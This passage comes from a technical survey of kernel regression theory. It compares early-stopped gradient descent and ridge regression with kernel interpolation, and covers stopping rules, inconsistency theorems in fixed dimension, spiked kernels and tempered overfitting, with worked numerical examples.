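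The optimal stopping time follows from a short calculation, if one treats the sample eigenvalues as equal to the true ones. The bias at time t is Σ λ_i e^(−2tλ_i) θ*_i². Each term equals λ_i^(2r) e^(−2tλ_i) times the corresponding term of the source condition, so the whole sum is at most the largest value that λ^(2r) e^(−2tλ) can take. The maximum is at λ = r/t, and it equals (r/(et))^(2r). The bias therefore falls at least as fast as t^(−2r). As for the variance, about t^(1/a) directions have eigenvalues above 1/t, and each adds about σ²/n. For fixed σ², setting t^(−2r) equal to t^(1/a)/n gives

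t = n^(a/(1+2ar)), with excess risk of order n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)).

This rate is minimax optimal, and gradient descent attains it for every a > 1 and every r ≥ 0, although at r = 0 the rate is constant and so guarantees nothing. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to two earlier papers, from 2017 and 2025, which together cover all these cases under slightly different assumptions. They also rederive it from their general bounds, but their version assumes independent coordinates, which kernel features generally lack.

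Take a = 2, r = 1/2, σ = 1 and n = 1,000. The calculation balances a bias of 1/t against a variance of √t/n. Both equal 0.01 at t = 100, when gradient descent has fitted about ten directions. Keeping the constants, with λ_i = i^(−2), gives these figures:

| Stopping time t | Directions fitted, about √t | Largest possible bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.021 |
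| 50 | 7 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.0002 | 0.032 | 0.033 |

The excess risk at t = 100 is near 0.01, whereas the interpolator's is about 1 on this spectrum. Increasing the data a thousandfold, to a million examples, raises the stopping time to 10,000 and reduces the excess risk a hundredfold, to roughly 0.0001. On the critical spectrum, where interpolation is consistent, the same increase only halves the interpolator's variance.

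Early stopping also takes less computation in the same example. Each step of kernel gradient descent takes about n² operations, so a hundred steps of size 1 take about 10^8. Solving directly for the interpolator or a single ridge estimate takes about n³, or 10^9. Ridge also needs a new solution for each penalty tried, whereas one run of gradient descent produces the estimates for all the stopping times.

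### Why ridge regression stops improving

Ridge regression reaches the minimax rate for r up to 1. For larger r, its worst-case rate stays at n^(−2a/(1+2a)) however smooth the true function is, an effect called saturation. Yao and colleagues explain saturation by comparing the filters of ridge and gradient flow. In a direction with λ = 1, gradient flow at t = 100 leaves a fraction e^(−100) of the signal unfitted, which is effectively zero. Ridge with ρ = 0.01 leaves about 1%, so its squared bias is about ρ² times the squared coefficient.

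Ridge's shrinkage of the strong directions hardly matters for a rough function, because the unfitted weak directions contribute more bias. For r > 1, the weak directions contain so little signal that the ρ² bias from shrinkage dominates. Ridge can reduce this bias only with a smaller penalty, which admits more noise. Balancing ρ² against the variance, ρ^(−1/a)/n, gives ρ = n^(−a/(1+2a)) and the saturated rate. Gradient descent does not saturate in this way, because it fits the strong directions exponentially fast. Yao and colleagues based this contrast between the two methods on the best upper bounds then available. According to Wu and colleagues, the first formal proof that ridge saturates came only in 2023.

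The practical difference can be small. With a = 2 and r = 2, the exponents are 8/9 for gradient descent and 4/5 for ridge. Ignoring constants, ridge's excess risk is then 1.8 times that of gradient descent at a thousand examples and 3.4 times at a million. Also, with a = 2, ridge saturates only if the true function has more than about two derivatives.

### Choosing the stopping time from the data

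The formula for t contains a and r, and r describes a function that nobody has seen. Yao and colleagues' stopping rule needs r as well. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Early Stopping and Non-parametric Regression*, gave a rule that one can compute from the training data, for true functions with kernel norm at most 1. It uses the local Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well functions of limited size can fit random noise. With s_i for the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by n, the rule is to stop just before

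(σ²/n) Σ min(ts_i, 1) > 1/(4e²t).

The left side estimates the variance. Each direction counts fully if s_i exceeds 1/t and in proportion to ts_i otherwise. The right side is a fixed fraction of the bound on the bias. The rule therefore balances variance against bias, using measured eigenvalues instead of an assumed power law. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the rule attains the minimax rate at new inputs for power-law spectra with r = 1/2, without assuming independent coordinates. For kernels with only m nonzero eigenvalues, the error is of order σ²m/n.

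The rule's constants are conservative. In the worked example it stops at t ≈ 7, where the worst-case excess risk is about 0.03, nearly three times the smallest sum in the table. The error still shrinks at the optimal rate as n grows. The rule also requires both a kernel suited to the true function and a value for the noise variance, which Raskutti and colleagues estimated from the data in their simulations.

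An older alternative is the discrepancy principle, which stops when the average squared training error has fallen to σ². The true function has a training error of about σ², so going lower means fitting noise. This rule requires the noise variance but no eigenvalues. But the average squared noise in a particular sample differs from σ². With 1,000 Gaussian errors and σ = 1, the typical difference is 0.045. In the worked example, fitting noise has lowered the training error by only about 0.025 at t = 100, so chance can make the rule stop much too early or much too late. Celisse and Wahl proved in *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms* (2021) that the plain rule adapts to unknown smoothness where only slow rates are possible. Smoothing the residuals before comparing them with the noise level extends this result to faster rates.

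Stein's unbiased risk estimate corrects the training error for the noise already fitted. It adds 2σ²/n for each fitted direction and subtracts σ², and training stops when the result begins to rise. This rule also requires the noise variance, and Raskutti and colleagues knew of no guarantee for early stopping with it.

Stopping with held-out data requires no knowledge of the noise, the eigenvalues or the smoothness. One trains on part of the sample and stops when the error on the rest begins to rise. This leaves fewer examples for training. If the excess risk falls as n^(−2/3), training on half the examples multiplies it by about 1.6. Raskutti and colleagues compared their rule with Stein's estimate and with holding out half the data. They used a piecewise linear function and 10 to 300 examples, averaging over 10,000 trials. With more than 50 examples, their rule had the lowest error. They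 caution that the function suited their kernel, and that the other two methods may perform better when the kernel is a poor match.

Wei, Yang and Wainwright, in *Early stopping for kernel boosting algorithms* (2017), extended the theory beyond squared error to the losses behind LogitBoost and AdaBoost, two boosting methods for classification. When the eigenvalues follow a power law and the true function has finite kernel norm, the stopping time is of order n^(a/(1+a)), as in the calculation above with r = 1/2. They tested the exponent with a = 2, stopping at (7n)^κ. The predicted κ = 2/3 did nearly as well as the best stopping time, while κ = 1/3 and κ = 1 did clearly worse. The factor 7 doesn't come from the theory, and the stopping time depends on the noise level and the eigenvalues. The guarantee is for the average of the iterates up to the stopping time, though the last iterate behaved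 similarly in their simulations.

### Stopping early in other geometries

Gradient descent from zero favours solutions with a small Euclidean norm, which is a poor preference if only a few of many coefficients matter. Mirror descent changes it. One chooses a convex function ψ, called the potential, and takes the gradient step on ∇ψ(θ) instead of on θ:

∇ψ(θ_(t+1)) = ∇ψ(θ_t) − η∇L(θ_t),

where L is the training error and η the step size. The choice ψ = ‖θ‖²/2 gives back gradient descent. Other potentials favour solutions that are small in a different sense, for example in the sum of absolute coefficients, the ℓ1 norm. For most of them the estimate is no longer linear in the labels, so the spectral filters do not apply.

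Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* that the link between time and penalty holds without spectral filters. After t steps of gradient descent from zero with step size η on any smooth convex loss, the loss at θ_t plus (ρ/4)‖θ_t‖² is at most the minimum over θ of the loss plus ρ‖θ‖², where ρ = 1/(ηt). For logistic regression and similar models, their bounds for early-stopped gradient descent have the same rate as those for ridge penalties. This argument is more general than the spectral one but less sharp.

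Wegel, Kur and Rebeschini (2025), in *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression*, obtain sharper results for squared error. Suppose θ* lies in a known convex set, such as all vectors with ℓ1 norm at most τ. The standard estimator is least squares restricted to that set. Wegel and colleagues construct a potential for any such set and prove that mirror descent, stopped at the best time, satisfies nearly the same risk bound, even when p is far larger than n. For the ℓ1 norm, with suitably scaled inputs, the bound is of order

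τ·√(log(ep/(τ√n))/n),

which is minimax optimal under mild conditions on p and n. An earlier analysis of a similar method had given τ·(log p)^(3/2)/√n. With τ = 1, n = 1,000 and p = 10,000, the two expressions are about 0.08 and 0.88. Much of the improvement came from squaring the potential.

The guarantee's constants are loose, since a direct comparison with the worst-case risk of restricted least squares includes a factor of at least 84, which Wegel and colleagues did not try to reduce. The guarantee also covers error only at the training inputs, so it is not evidence against benign overfitting, which concerns new inputs. The theorems of Bühlmann and Yu and of Wei and colleagues have the same restriction.

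### Does an ideal stopping time overstate the case?

Several of these theorems use a stopping time that no one could know in practice. Bühlmann and Yu show that a suitable number of repetitions exists, and Wegel and colleagues say that their stopping time is "not necessarily computable", since it may depend on the true coefficients and the noise in the sample. Using an ideal stopping time also favours early stopping by construction, because interpolation is one of the points on the path.

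The objection is weaker for power-law spectra. Raskutti and colleagues' rule reaches the optimal rate without requiring the ideal stopping time, and the stopping time need not be precise. In the worked example, any stopping time from 20 to 200 gives a worst-case excess risk within 50% of the smallest.

Bühlmann and Yu's experiments give some idea of how much the error increases when the number of repetitions is chosen from the data. They used five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn. On 330 measurements of ozone in Los Angeles, the test error was 17.78, compared with 17.50 for the best number in hindsight. These errors differ by 1.6%, but they include noise that no method can predict, so the relative difference in excess risk may be larger. In a simulation with 100 input variables and 200 examples, where they could exclude that noise, the errors were 11.87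 and 10.69, a difference of 11%.

An 11% loss is trivial when interpolation would multiply the error by a hundred, as it does for λ_i = i^(−2) at n = 1,000. It matters more on spectra with thousands of weak directions per strong one, where the interpolator can already be close to the best point on the path, so an imperfect choice of t can add more error than stopping at the best t would remove.

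## The case that kernel interpolation fails when the input dimension is fixed

Standard kernels on low-dimensional inputs lack the many weak directions that make fitting noise harmless in linear regression. Most results concern kernels whose norm is a Sobolev norm of order s, which sums the squared sizes of a function and its derivatives up to order s. In dimension d, the i-th eigenvalue of such a kernel falls like i^(−2s/d). Since s must exceed d/2, the power-law exponent a = 2s/d is always above 1. The Laplace kernel has s = (d+1)/2, so a = 1 + 1/d. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall faster than any power of i.

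The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues would rule out consistency for such a spectrum, but it assumes independent coordinates. Kernel interpolation therefore needed separate proofs, several of which use the geometry of the training inputs instead of the spectrum.

### One dimension, worked out

When d = 1 and a Laplace kernel has a fixed length scale h, the minimum-norm interpolator nearly joins neighbouring data points with straight lines once the training inputs lie much closer together than h. At a fraction u of the way from one training input to the next, noise shifts the line by (1−u)ε_i + uε_(i+1), which has variance σ²((1−u)² + u²). The average over u is 2σ²/3. More data leave this average unchanged, because the prediction at a new input still depends on only two noisy labels.

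With a shorter length scale, the interpolator sags towards zero between the data points. That reduces the noise there, but also the signal. For many equally spaced training inputs one can calculate both effects exactly. Here S² is the average squared value of the true function:

| Spacing divided by h | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Total if S² = σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.67σ² | 0 | 0.67σ² |
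| 1 | 0.59σ² | 0.007S² | 0.60σ² |
| 3 | 0.33σ² | 0.19S² | 0.51σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.70S² | 0.80σ² |

The smallest possible total is about 0.50σ², at a ratio of about 2.5. The values in the table do not depend on n, so shrinking h as n grows does not help.

### Why narrow spikes cost too much

At most training inputs, a minimum-norm interpolator's deviation from the true function cannot be much narrower than the spacing between data points. The clearest version of this argument is in Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*.

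The proof starts with an interpolator built by hand. It has a bump at each training input, whose height is the label and whose width is about the distance to the nearest neighbour, typically n^(−1/d). A bump of width w has s-th derivatives of size w^(−s) over a volume of w^d, so it adds about w^(d−2s) to the squared norm. The n bumps together have a squared norm of order n^(2s/d), so the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator is at most of that order.

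Next they show that a fixed fraction of the training inputs have both appreciable noise and no neighbour much closer than n^(−1/d). Near each of these inputs, the interpolator forms a spike as it passes through the noisy label and returns to the true function, and a narrower spike requires a larger norm. For the Laplace kernel in three dimensions, s = 2 and a spike of width w has a squared norm of about 1/w, so halving the width of every spike doubles their squared norm. With a norm of the size just calculated, most spikes must therefore be at least a constant fraction of n^(−1/d) wide. Each of these causes a squared error of order σ² over a volume of order 1/n, and there are about n of them, so the total error does not shrink as n grows.

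### Which kernels the theorems cover

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) proved the first of these results in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*. They showed that for the Laplace kernel in any fixed odd dimension, the interpolator's excess risk stays above a positive constant with probability tending to 1. They assume that the inputs come from a density on the unit ball that is bounded above and away from zero, that the true function is smooth and not identically zero, and that the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The bound holds for all length scales at once, so it applies even when the length scale is chosen from the data. The proof has the same two cases as the table. If the length scale h is at least comparable to n^(−1/d), fitting the noise also distorts predictions at new inputs, and if h is much smaller, the interpolator fails to capture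 the true function. The proof assumes odd d for convenience, because (d+1)/2 is then a whole number and the norm involves only ordinary derivatives.

Buchholz (2022) removed that restriction in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise and covers Sobolev kernels with s between d/2 and 3d/4, again with any length scale below 1. This range includes the Laplace kernel in every dimension above 2 but excludes many smoother kernels. In three dimensions, for example, s must be between 1.5 and 2.25.

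The closest pairs of inputs are the obstacle for smoother kernels. Among 1,000 random inputs in three dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is of order n^(−1/3) = 0.1, but the closest pair is only about n^(−2/3) = 0.01 apart. If two inputs that close have different noisy labels, the interpolator must be steep between them. When s exceeds d, a few such pairs can account for most of the interpolator's norm, so a bound on the total norm no longer rules out narrow spikes everywhere else. Buchholz expects that the method could be extended to s = d, and conjectures that still smoother kernels are also inconsistent.

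Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, place the training inputs on a regular grid, so no two are especially close together. They use periodic, translation-invariant kernels, including versions of the Gaussian and Laplace kernels. They prove that, for any nonzero true function and any length scale, the interpolator does not converge to the true function.

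The grid also makes the role of the spectrum visible, because the eigenfunctions of these kernels are waves. With N grid points along each axis, two waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of N agree at every training input. Nothing in the data can tell them apart, and the minimum-norm interpolator divides whatever it fits among them in proportion to their eigenvalues. Each group of indistinguishable waves then adds

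(σ²/n) · Σλ² / (Σλ)²

to the variance, with both sums over the group. The second factor is 1/R, where R is the effective rank of the group. There are n groups, so the variance is small only if R is large in most of them. For straight-line interpolation in one dimension, R rises from 1 at the lowest frequency to just 3 at the highest, and the average of 1/R is the 2/3 found above. For a Gaussian kernel with a fixed length scale, the lowest frequency in nearly every group takes almost everything, so the variance tends to σ². A very short length scale flattens the spectrum and makes R large, but the interpolator then divides the signal among the same waves and loses most of it.

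Real inputs seldom lie on a grid. In *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly*, Li, Zhang and Lin (2023) returned to random inputs and covered a much wider class of kernels. They assume power-law eigenvalues, a mild continuity condition, and an embedding condition that limits how sharply the eigenfunctions can peak. Sobolev kernels of every order satisfy these assumptions, as does the neural tangent kernel on a sphere, which describes how very wide neural networks learn under gradient descent when their weights hardly move. The Gaussian kernel doesn't, because its eigenvalues fall faster than a power law.

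Li and colleagues base their proof on the fact that a ridge penalty can only reduce the variance, so the variance with any penalty ρ is a lower bound for the interpolator's. The variance with penalty ρ is about σ²ρ^(−1/a)/n. Earlier work had established this formula for penalties down to about n^(−1/2), which for a = 2 gives a lower bound of only n^(−3/4). Li and colleagues extend it to penalties almost as small as n^(−a), where the formula gives nearly a constant. They conclude that for any ε > 0, the excess risk is at least a constant times σ²n^(−ε) once n is large enough.

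That bound rules out any useful rate of convergence but, as they acknowledge, not consistency, since an excess risk of 1/ln n would satisfy it. Their theorem also concerns a single kernel, whereas the theorems of Rakhlin and Zhai and of Buchholz let the length scale vary with the data.

*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) closes the first gap for spheres. It covers kernels that depend only on the angle between two inputs and have a Sobolev norm of any order above d/2, including the kernels of wide ReLU networks. The interpolator's expected excess risk is at least cσ² at every sample size n, where c > 0 does not depend on n. This bound applies to the average over training sets, so it is slightly weaker than one that holds for almost every training set.

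### Late stopping, derivatives and other norms

Haas and colleagues extend the inconsistency result to functions that fit the training data only partly, which matters because training usually ends before the fit is exact. Under Buchholz's assumptions, they consider any function whose average squared training error is below σ² by a fixed fraction, say 10%, and whose norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolator's. They prove that its excess risk stays above a positive constant. Gradient flow and ridge regression satisfy the norm condition at every stopping time and penalty, so they are inconsistent whenever they keep fitting a fixed share of the noise. A well-chosen stopping time avoids this because the share of noise fitted goes to zero as n grows.

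The survey *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives the whole curve between these two cases for power-law spectra. Up to a stopping time of order n^a, the variance grows like t^(1/a)/n. Beyond that, gradient flow behaves like interpolation, and its excess risk cannot fall even as fast as a small power of 1/ln n. In the earlier example with a = 2 and n = 1,000, where stopping near t = 100 was best, the interpolating regime begins around t = 1,000,000. Training a hundred times too long, to t = 10,000, gives a variance of about 0.1σ². This loses a good deal of accuracy but is still far better than interpolating.

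Other uses of a fitted function require its derivatives. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, measures the error in norms between ordinary squared error and the kernel's own norm. For Sobolev kernels, the interpolator's error goes to infinity in every norm that includes any positive amount of smoothness. The one-dimensional example shows why, since noise gives each straight line a slope error of about √2·σn when the training inputs are 1/n apart. Yang also drops Li and colleagues' continuity assumption but gets the same n^(−ε) bound for ordinary squared error. Exploding derivatives alone are not evidence against benign overfitting, since an interpolator with harmless narrow spikes would also have them.

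Karhadkar and colleagues go beyond kernel regression by using norms that sum the p-th powers of the derivatives for any p ≥ 1, of which only p = 2 corresponds to a kernel. For other values of p, the minimum-norm interpolator is not linear in the labels, and the eigenvalue arguments no longer apply. Their theorem covers absolute error and many other losses, and noise whose size depends on the input. It also covers every interpolator whose norm is within a factor γ of the smallest possible, with a lower bound proportional to γ^(−pd/(kp−d)), where k is the number of derivatives in the norm. With p = 2, k = 2 and d = 3, the bound is proportional to γ^(−6). An interpolator with twice the minimum norm can have spikes a quarter as wide, which fill 1/64 as much volume.

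This result doesn't cover smoother functions either, because k must lie strictly between d/p and 1.5d/p. When p = 2, no whole number k lies in that range in dimensions 1, 2 or 4.

None of these proofs gives a useful account of how the constant depends on d. Haas and colleagues note that, according to other work, the constant decreases as d increases. An inconsistent interpolator in twenty dimensions could therefore have a small error at any realistic sample size.

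### Adding a spike to the kernel

The exponent in γ^(−6) points to a way out: an interpolator whose norm grows much faster than the minimum can have spikes that shrink relative to the spacing. Haas and colleagues obtain one by changing the kernel. They add to an ordinary kernel k a second one that is zero, for practical purposes, unless two inputs almost coincide:

k(x, z) + nρ·exp(−‖x−z‖/w), with w very small.

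Two different training inputs are then so far apart that the second term is negligible between them, so it changes only the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which becomes K + nρI. Ridge regression with penalty ρ inverts the same matrix, so its weights α are the same. At a new input, the second term is almost always negligible, and the prediction is that of ridge regression. At a training input x_i, the second term adds nρα_i, which is exactly the difference between y_i and the ridge prediction.

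The spike must be narrower than the distance between the closest pair of inputs. For 1,000 training inputs in two dimensions, the theorem's condition requires a width below about 0.00006, although the typical spacing is around 0.03. With suitable ρ and w, the interpolator is consistent in any fixed dimension. If the true function has s* > d/2 derivatives and the ordinary kernel is smoother than that, the excess risk falls at the minimax optimal rate n^(−2s*/(2s*+d)), up to a factor of log² n.

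This is consistent with the negative theorems. Haas and colleagues' own inconsistency theorem requires a norm, measured by a fixed kernel, that is comparable to the smallest possible, and the spikes violate that condition. Li and colleagues' theorem also concerns a fixed kernel, while the spiked kernel changes with n. Rakhlin and Zhai let the length scale vary, but signal and noise share that scale, whereas the spiked kernel has a long scale for the signal and a short one for the noise. The spiked kernel's second term adds many directions with small, nearly equal eigenvalues, which the ordinary kernel lacks. These eigenvalues sum to nρ, so they act as an implicit ridge of nρ/n = ρ.

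Haas and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks by adding a small, fast oscillation (amplitude 0.014, frequency 100) to the ReLU activation function. They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. The standard network overfitted harmfully, while the modified one fitted every label and came close to the best possible test error. Removing the oscillating part after training left the smooth signal. Other amplitudes and frequencies worked less well, and 15 points are too few to show how the method scales.

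### Weights that become infinite

An older way to interpolate needs no kernel matrix. The Nadaraya–Watson smoother predicts with a weighted average of nearby labels,

f(x) = Σ w(x−x_i)y_i / Σ w(x−x_i).

A smoother that gives the training input x_i the weight ‖x−x_i‖^(−q) within a distance h, and zero beyond it, reproduces the label at each training input because the weight becomes infinite there. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov proved that such singular smoothers can attain the minimax rate in fixed dimension when q is below d/2.

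Suppose 100 training inputs lie within distance h of a new input in two dimensions, and q = 1/2. The variance of the prediction is then about 0.011σ², compared with 0.010σ² for a plain average of the same labels. Interpolation adds little variance here because one label receives more than half the total weight only within about h/18,000 of its training input, which is tiny compared with the typical spacing of around h/10.

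The inconsistency theorems do not apply to this smoother, because it does not minimise a norm and its weight function is not a kernel in the sense of an inner product of features. Singular weights do not guarantee success, however. Karhadkar and colleagues cite Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, who found that Nadaraya–Watson interpolators can overfit benignly or harmfully, depending on how local the weights are.

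### Is the spike more than averaging followed by memorising?

The spiked interpolator is ridge regression plus a correction that matters only in a vanishing part of the input space, so interpolating does not improve its prediction error. Adding a sufficiently narrow bump at each training input to match its label would turn any consistent estimator, including early-stopped gradient descent, into a consistent interpolator. Haas and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, that with the right kernel, overfitting is neither intrinsically helpful nor harmful.

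The same description fits benign overfitting in linear regression, so if it makes the spiked kernel uninteresting, it makes the linear case uninteresting too. But in the linear case, the implicit ridge comes from the data's spectrum. In fixed dimension, the user has to supply it by choosing the height of the spike or the distance h and adjusting that value as n grows, which is the same choice as picking a ridge penalty or a stopping time.

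## The case that interpolation costs a bounded amount

The inconsistency theorems give a lower bound on the excess risk of kernel interpolation in fixed dimension, but no upper bound. An interpolator is inconsistent whether its excess risk converges to 0.05σ² or grows without limit as the sample grows, though few users would treat these cases alike. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that for many interpolators used in practice, the excess risk from fitting noise stays bounded but does not vanish.

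Mallinar and colleagues classify learning methods by the limit of the excess risk as n grows with the data distribution fixed. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. Every method belongs to one of these classes unless its excess risk has no limit. Nearest-neighbour regression is tempered, with an excess risk that tends to σ². Linear regression with p = n is catastrophic. Mallinar and colleagues also found tempered behaviour in neural networks trained to interpolation, but their theorem covers only kernel regression.

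For a kernel with a fixed spectrum, the theorem gives these cases:

- the critical spectrum 1/(i·log^b i), with b > 1, again makes interpolation benign;
- a power law i^(−a) with a > 1 makes it tempered;
- eigenvalues that fall as fast as i^(−log i), or faster, make it catastrophic;
- adding a fixed positive number δ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix makes the fit benign for every spectrum.

In the notation used here, the last case is ridge regression with penalty ρ = δ/n, so the penalty shrinks as the sample grows. The theorem also requires that the eigenvalues have a finite sum and that no signal lies in directions with eigenvalue zero.

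### The size of the cost

The sharper variance formula from the linear case turns these classes into numbers. As before, κ solves

Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) = n,

and write g_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ), which is the fraction of direction i that a ridge penalty of size κ would fit. The fractions add up to n, because the interpolator has n labels to fit. With J = (1/n) Σ g_i², the formula gives

variance = σ²J/(1 − J), bias = Σ (1 − g_i)² λ_iθ*_i² / (1 − J).

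J measures how sharply the interpolator separates the directions it fits from those it does not. If it fitted exactly n directions completely and the rest not at all, J would be 1 and the variance infinite. If it fitted a great many directions slightly, J would be near zero. For a fixed spectrum, κ tends to zero as n grows, so the bias vanishes unless J tends to 1, and J alone determines the class.

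Mallinar and colleagues took the formula from work that used non-rigorous methods from statistical physics. Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, proved a version for ridge regression that holds for any p, including infinite p. Their error bounds are relative to the bias and the variance, so the approximation stays useful when both are close to zero. Earlier proofs required p to grow in proportion to n and allowed an additive error, which could be larger than the risk itself when the risk was small. Cheng and Montanari also cover nearly interpolating models with many more parameters than examples. They assume either that the coordinates are independent and subgaussian or that the data satisfy a concentration property that permits some dependence between coordinates.

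For a power law, the calculation takes a few lines. When n is large, one can replace the sums with integrals over x from zero to infinity, with g(x) = 1/(1 + κx^a). Differentiating gives

x·g′(x) = −a·g(x)(1 − g(x)).

Now integrate both sides. Integration by parts turns the left side into −∫g, which is −n. The right side is −a(n − nJ). Hence 1 − J = 1/a, and the excess risk tends to

σ²J/(1 − J) = (a − 1)σ².

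For exponentially falling eigenvalues e^(−i), the same steps give 1 − J ≈ 1/n and a variance of about (n − 1)σ².

| Eigenvalues | Limit of J | Excess risk for large n |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i·log² i) | 0 | tends to 0 |
| i^(−1.05) | 0.05 | 0.05σ² |
| i^(−1.5) | 0.33 | 0.5σ² |
| i^(−2) | 0.5 | σ² |
| i^(−4) | 0.75 | 3σ² |
| e^(−i) | 1 | about nσ² |

The total test error, noise included, is aσ². With a = 2, interpolation doubles the error of a perfect predictor, and with a = 1.05 it adds 5%. Mallinar and colleagues checked the formula in simulations with Gaussian features and 10,000 directions. At about a thousand examples, the test error was already close to aσ² for exponents between 1.5 and 4.

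When a is near 1, the implicit ridge κ is larger, which also slows the learning of the signal. At n = 1,000, the formula gives κ ≈ 0.0000025 for a = 2 and κ ≈ 0.017 for a = 1.05. The interpolator then recovers at least half of the signal along each of about 640 directions for a = 2, but only about 50 for a = 1.05. With a = 1.05, the noise does little harm, but the interpolator needs more data to learn most of the signal beyond the first 50 or so directions.

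The Laplace kernel has a = 1 + 1/d, so the formula predicts an excess risk of σ²/d. Smoother kernels have a higher predicted excess risk. For a Sobolev kernel of order s, it is (2s/d − 1)σ². In three dimensions, this equals σ²/3 for the Laplace kernel (s = 2) and σ² for s = 3.

A small explicit penalty removes most of this variance. With a = 2, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, so that ρ = 0.0001, the ridge version of the formula gives a variance of 0.08σ² instead of σ².

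### Comparing the interpolator with the best ridge predictor

An interpolator can do badly because it fitted the noise or because the problem is hard for any setting of the same model. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, separate the two. They define the cost of overfitting as the interpolator's test error divided by the test error of ridge regression with the best possible penalty. Both errors include the noise σ². They prove, taking the risk formula as exact, that

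cost of overfitting ≤ 1/(1 − J).

The right side depends on the spectrum and the sample size but not on the true function, which need not have finite kernel norm.

The proof is short. At any penalty, the formula for the test error is

(Σ (1 − g_i)² λ_iθ*_i² + σ²) / (1 − J),

where g_i and J now depend on the penalty. Raising the penalty raises κ, which lowers every g_i and so increases the numerator. The interpolator therefore has the smallest numerator of all. The best ridge predictor's error is at least its own numerator, since its denominator is at most 1, and so at least the interpolator's numerator. Dividing the interpolator's error by that numerator leaves 1/(1 − J). The unknown function enters only through the numerator, which is why no assumption about it is needed.

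The bound is exact when there is no signal, because the best penalty is then infinite and the best error is σ². It is also exact in the limit whenever the best-tuned ridge predictor is consistent. When the signal is hard to learn, the true ratio of the interpolator's test error to the best ridge predictor's can be much lower than the bound. For example, with isotropic inputs, p = 2n and ‖θ*‖² = 5σ², the bound 1/(1 − J) is 2. The interpolator's test error is 4.5σ² and the best ridge predictor's is about 4.1σ², a ratio of only 1.10. Most of the interpolator's excess risk of 3.5σ² comes from having too few examples, and tuning the penalty would not remove that part.

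The same argument shows that any positive penalty below the best one gives an error at most 1/(1 − J) times the best error. If J is close to zero, the error curve is therefore nearly flat from the best penalty down to zero.

To find J one must solve for κ, but the effective ranks give a bound directly. Zhou and colleagues prove that for any k below n with k + r_k above n,

1/(1 − J) ≤ 1 / [(1 − k/n)(1 − n/(k + r_k))].

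In the linear worked example with n = 100 and 9,999 weak directions, setting k = 1 gives a bound of 1.020, compared with 1.018 from solving for κ. Unlike the original theorem on benign overfitting, this inequality has no unspecified constants and doesn't require r_0 to be small compared with n.

For fixed spectra with infinitely many directions, Zhou and colleagues classify overfitting by the limit of k/r_k. It is benign if the limit is zero, tempered if the limit is positive and finite, and catastrophic if the limit is infinite. For a power law, the limit is a − 1, which equals the excess risk in units of σ². Mallinar and colleagues had conjectured that overfitting is benign for spectra that decay more slowly than every power law with a > 1, and catastrophic for spectra that decay faster than every such power law. This criterion settles the question within the formula.

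The claim that interpolation increases error by at most a bounded factor depends heavily on including the noise in both errors. In the early-stopping example with a = 2 and n = 1,000, stopping cut the excess risk from about σ² to 0.01σ². The ratio of test errors is about 2, but the ratio of excess risks is about 100, and would be about 10,000 with a million examples. People who argue that the increase is bounded and people who argue for early stopping can both be right about this example, because the first group compares test errors and the second compares excess risks.

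The noise level determines which ratio is more useful. If noise makes up 1% of the label variance, doubling the test error lowers the share of variance explained from 99% to 98%. If noise makes up half the variance, doubling the error makes the predictor no better than always outputting zero. An interpolator on a power-law spectrum eventually beats the zero predictor only if the signal variance exceeds (a − 1)σ².

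Comparing interpolation with the best ridge penalty is also not quite the same as comparing it with the best stopping time, since gradient descent can do better than ridge on very smooth functions. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (Cheng, 2026) extends the formulas of Cheng and Montanari to gradient flow and negative ridge penalties, under the same assumptions on the inputs. The result applies late in training, when gradient flow has begun to fit a fixed share of the n sample directions.

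### Gaussian kernels

The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i, so by the formula its interpolator is catastrophic in every fixed dimension. Mallinar and colleagues tested this with inputs on spheres and labels of pure noise. Without a penalty, the test error eventually rose by several orders of magnitude as n increased, while with a penalty of δ = 0.1 it went to zero. The unpenalized error began to rise at larger sample sizes in higher dimensions, and on a sphere of dimension 1,000 it had not begun to rise at a million examples. A high-dimensional dataset may therefore never be large enough to approach the limit that "catastrophic" describes.

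Practitioners, however, usually reduce the length scale as data accumulate. In *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024) study whether tuning the length scale can make the interpolator generalize well when inputs are uniform on a sphere of fixed dimension. As with the Laplace kernel, its performance depends on how the length scale compares with the typical spacing between training inputs, which is of order n^(−1/(d−1)) on a sphere in d-dimensional space.

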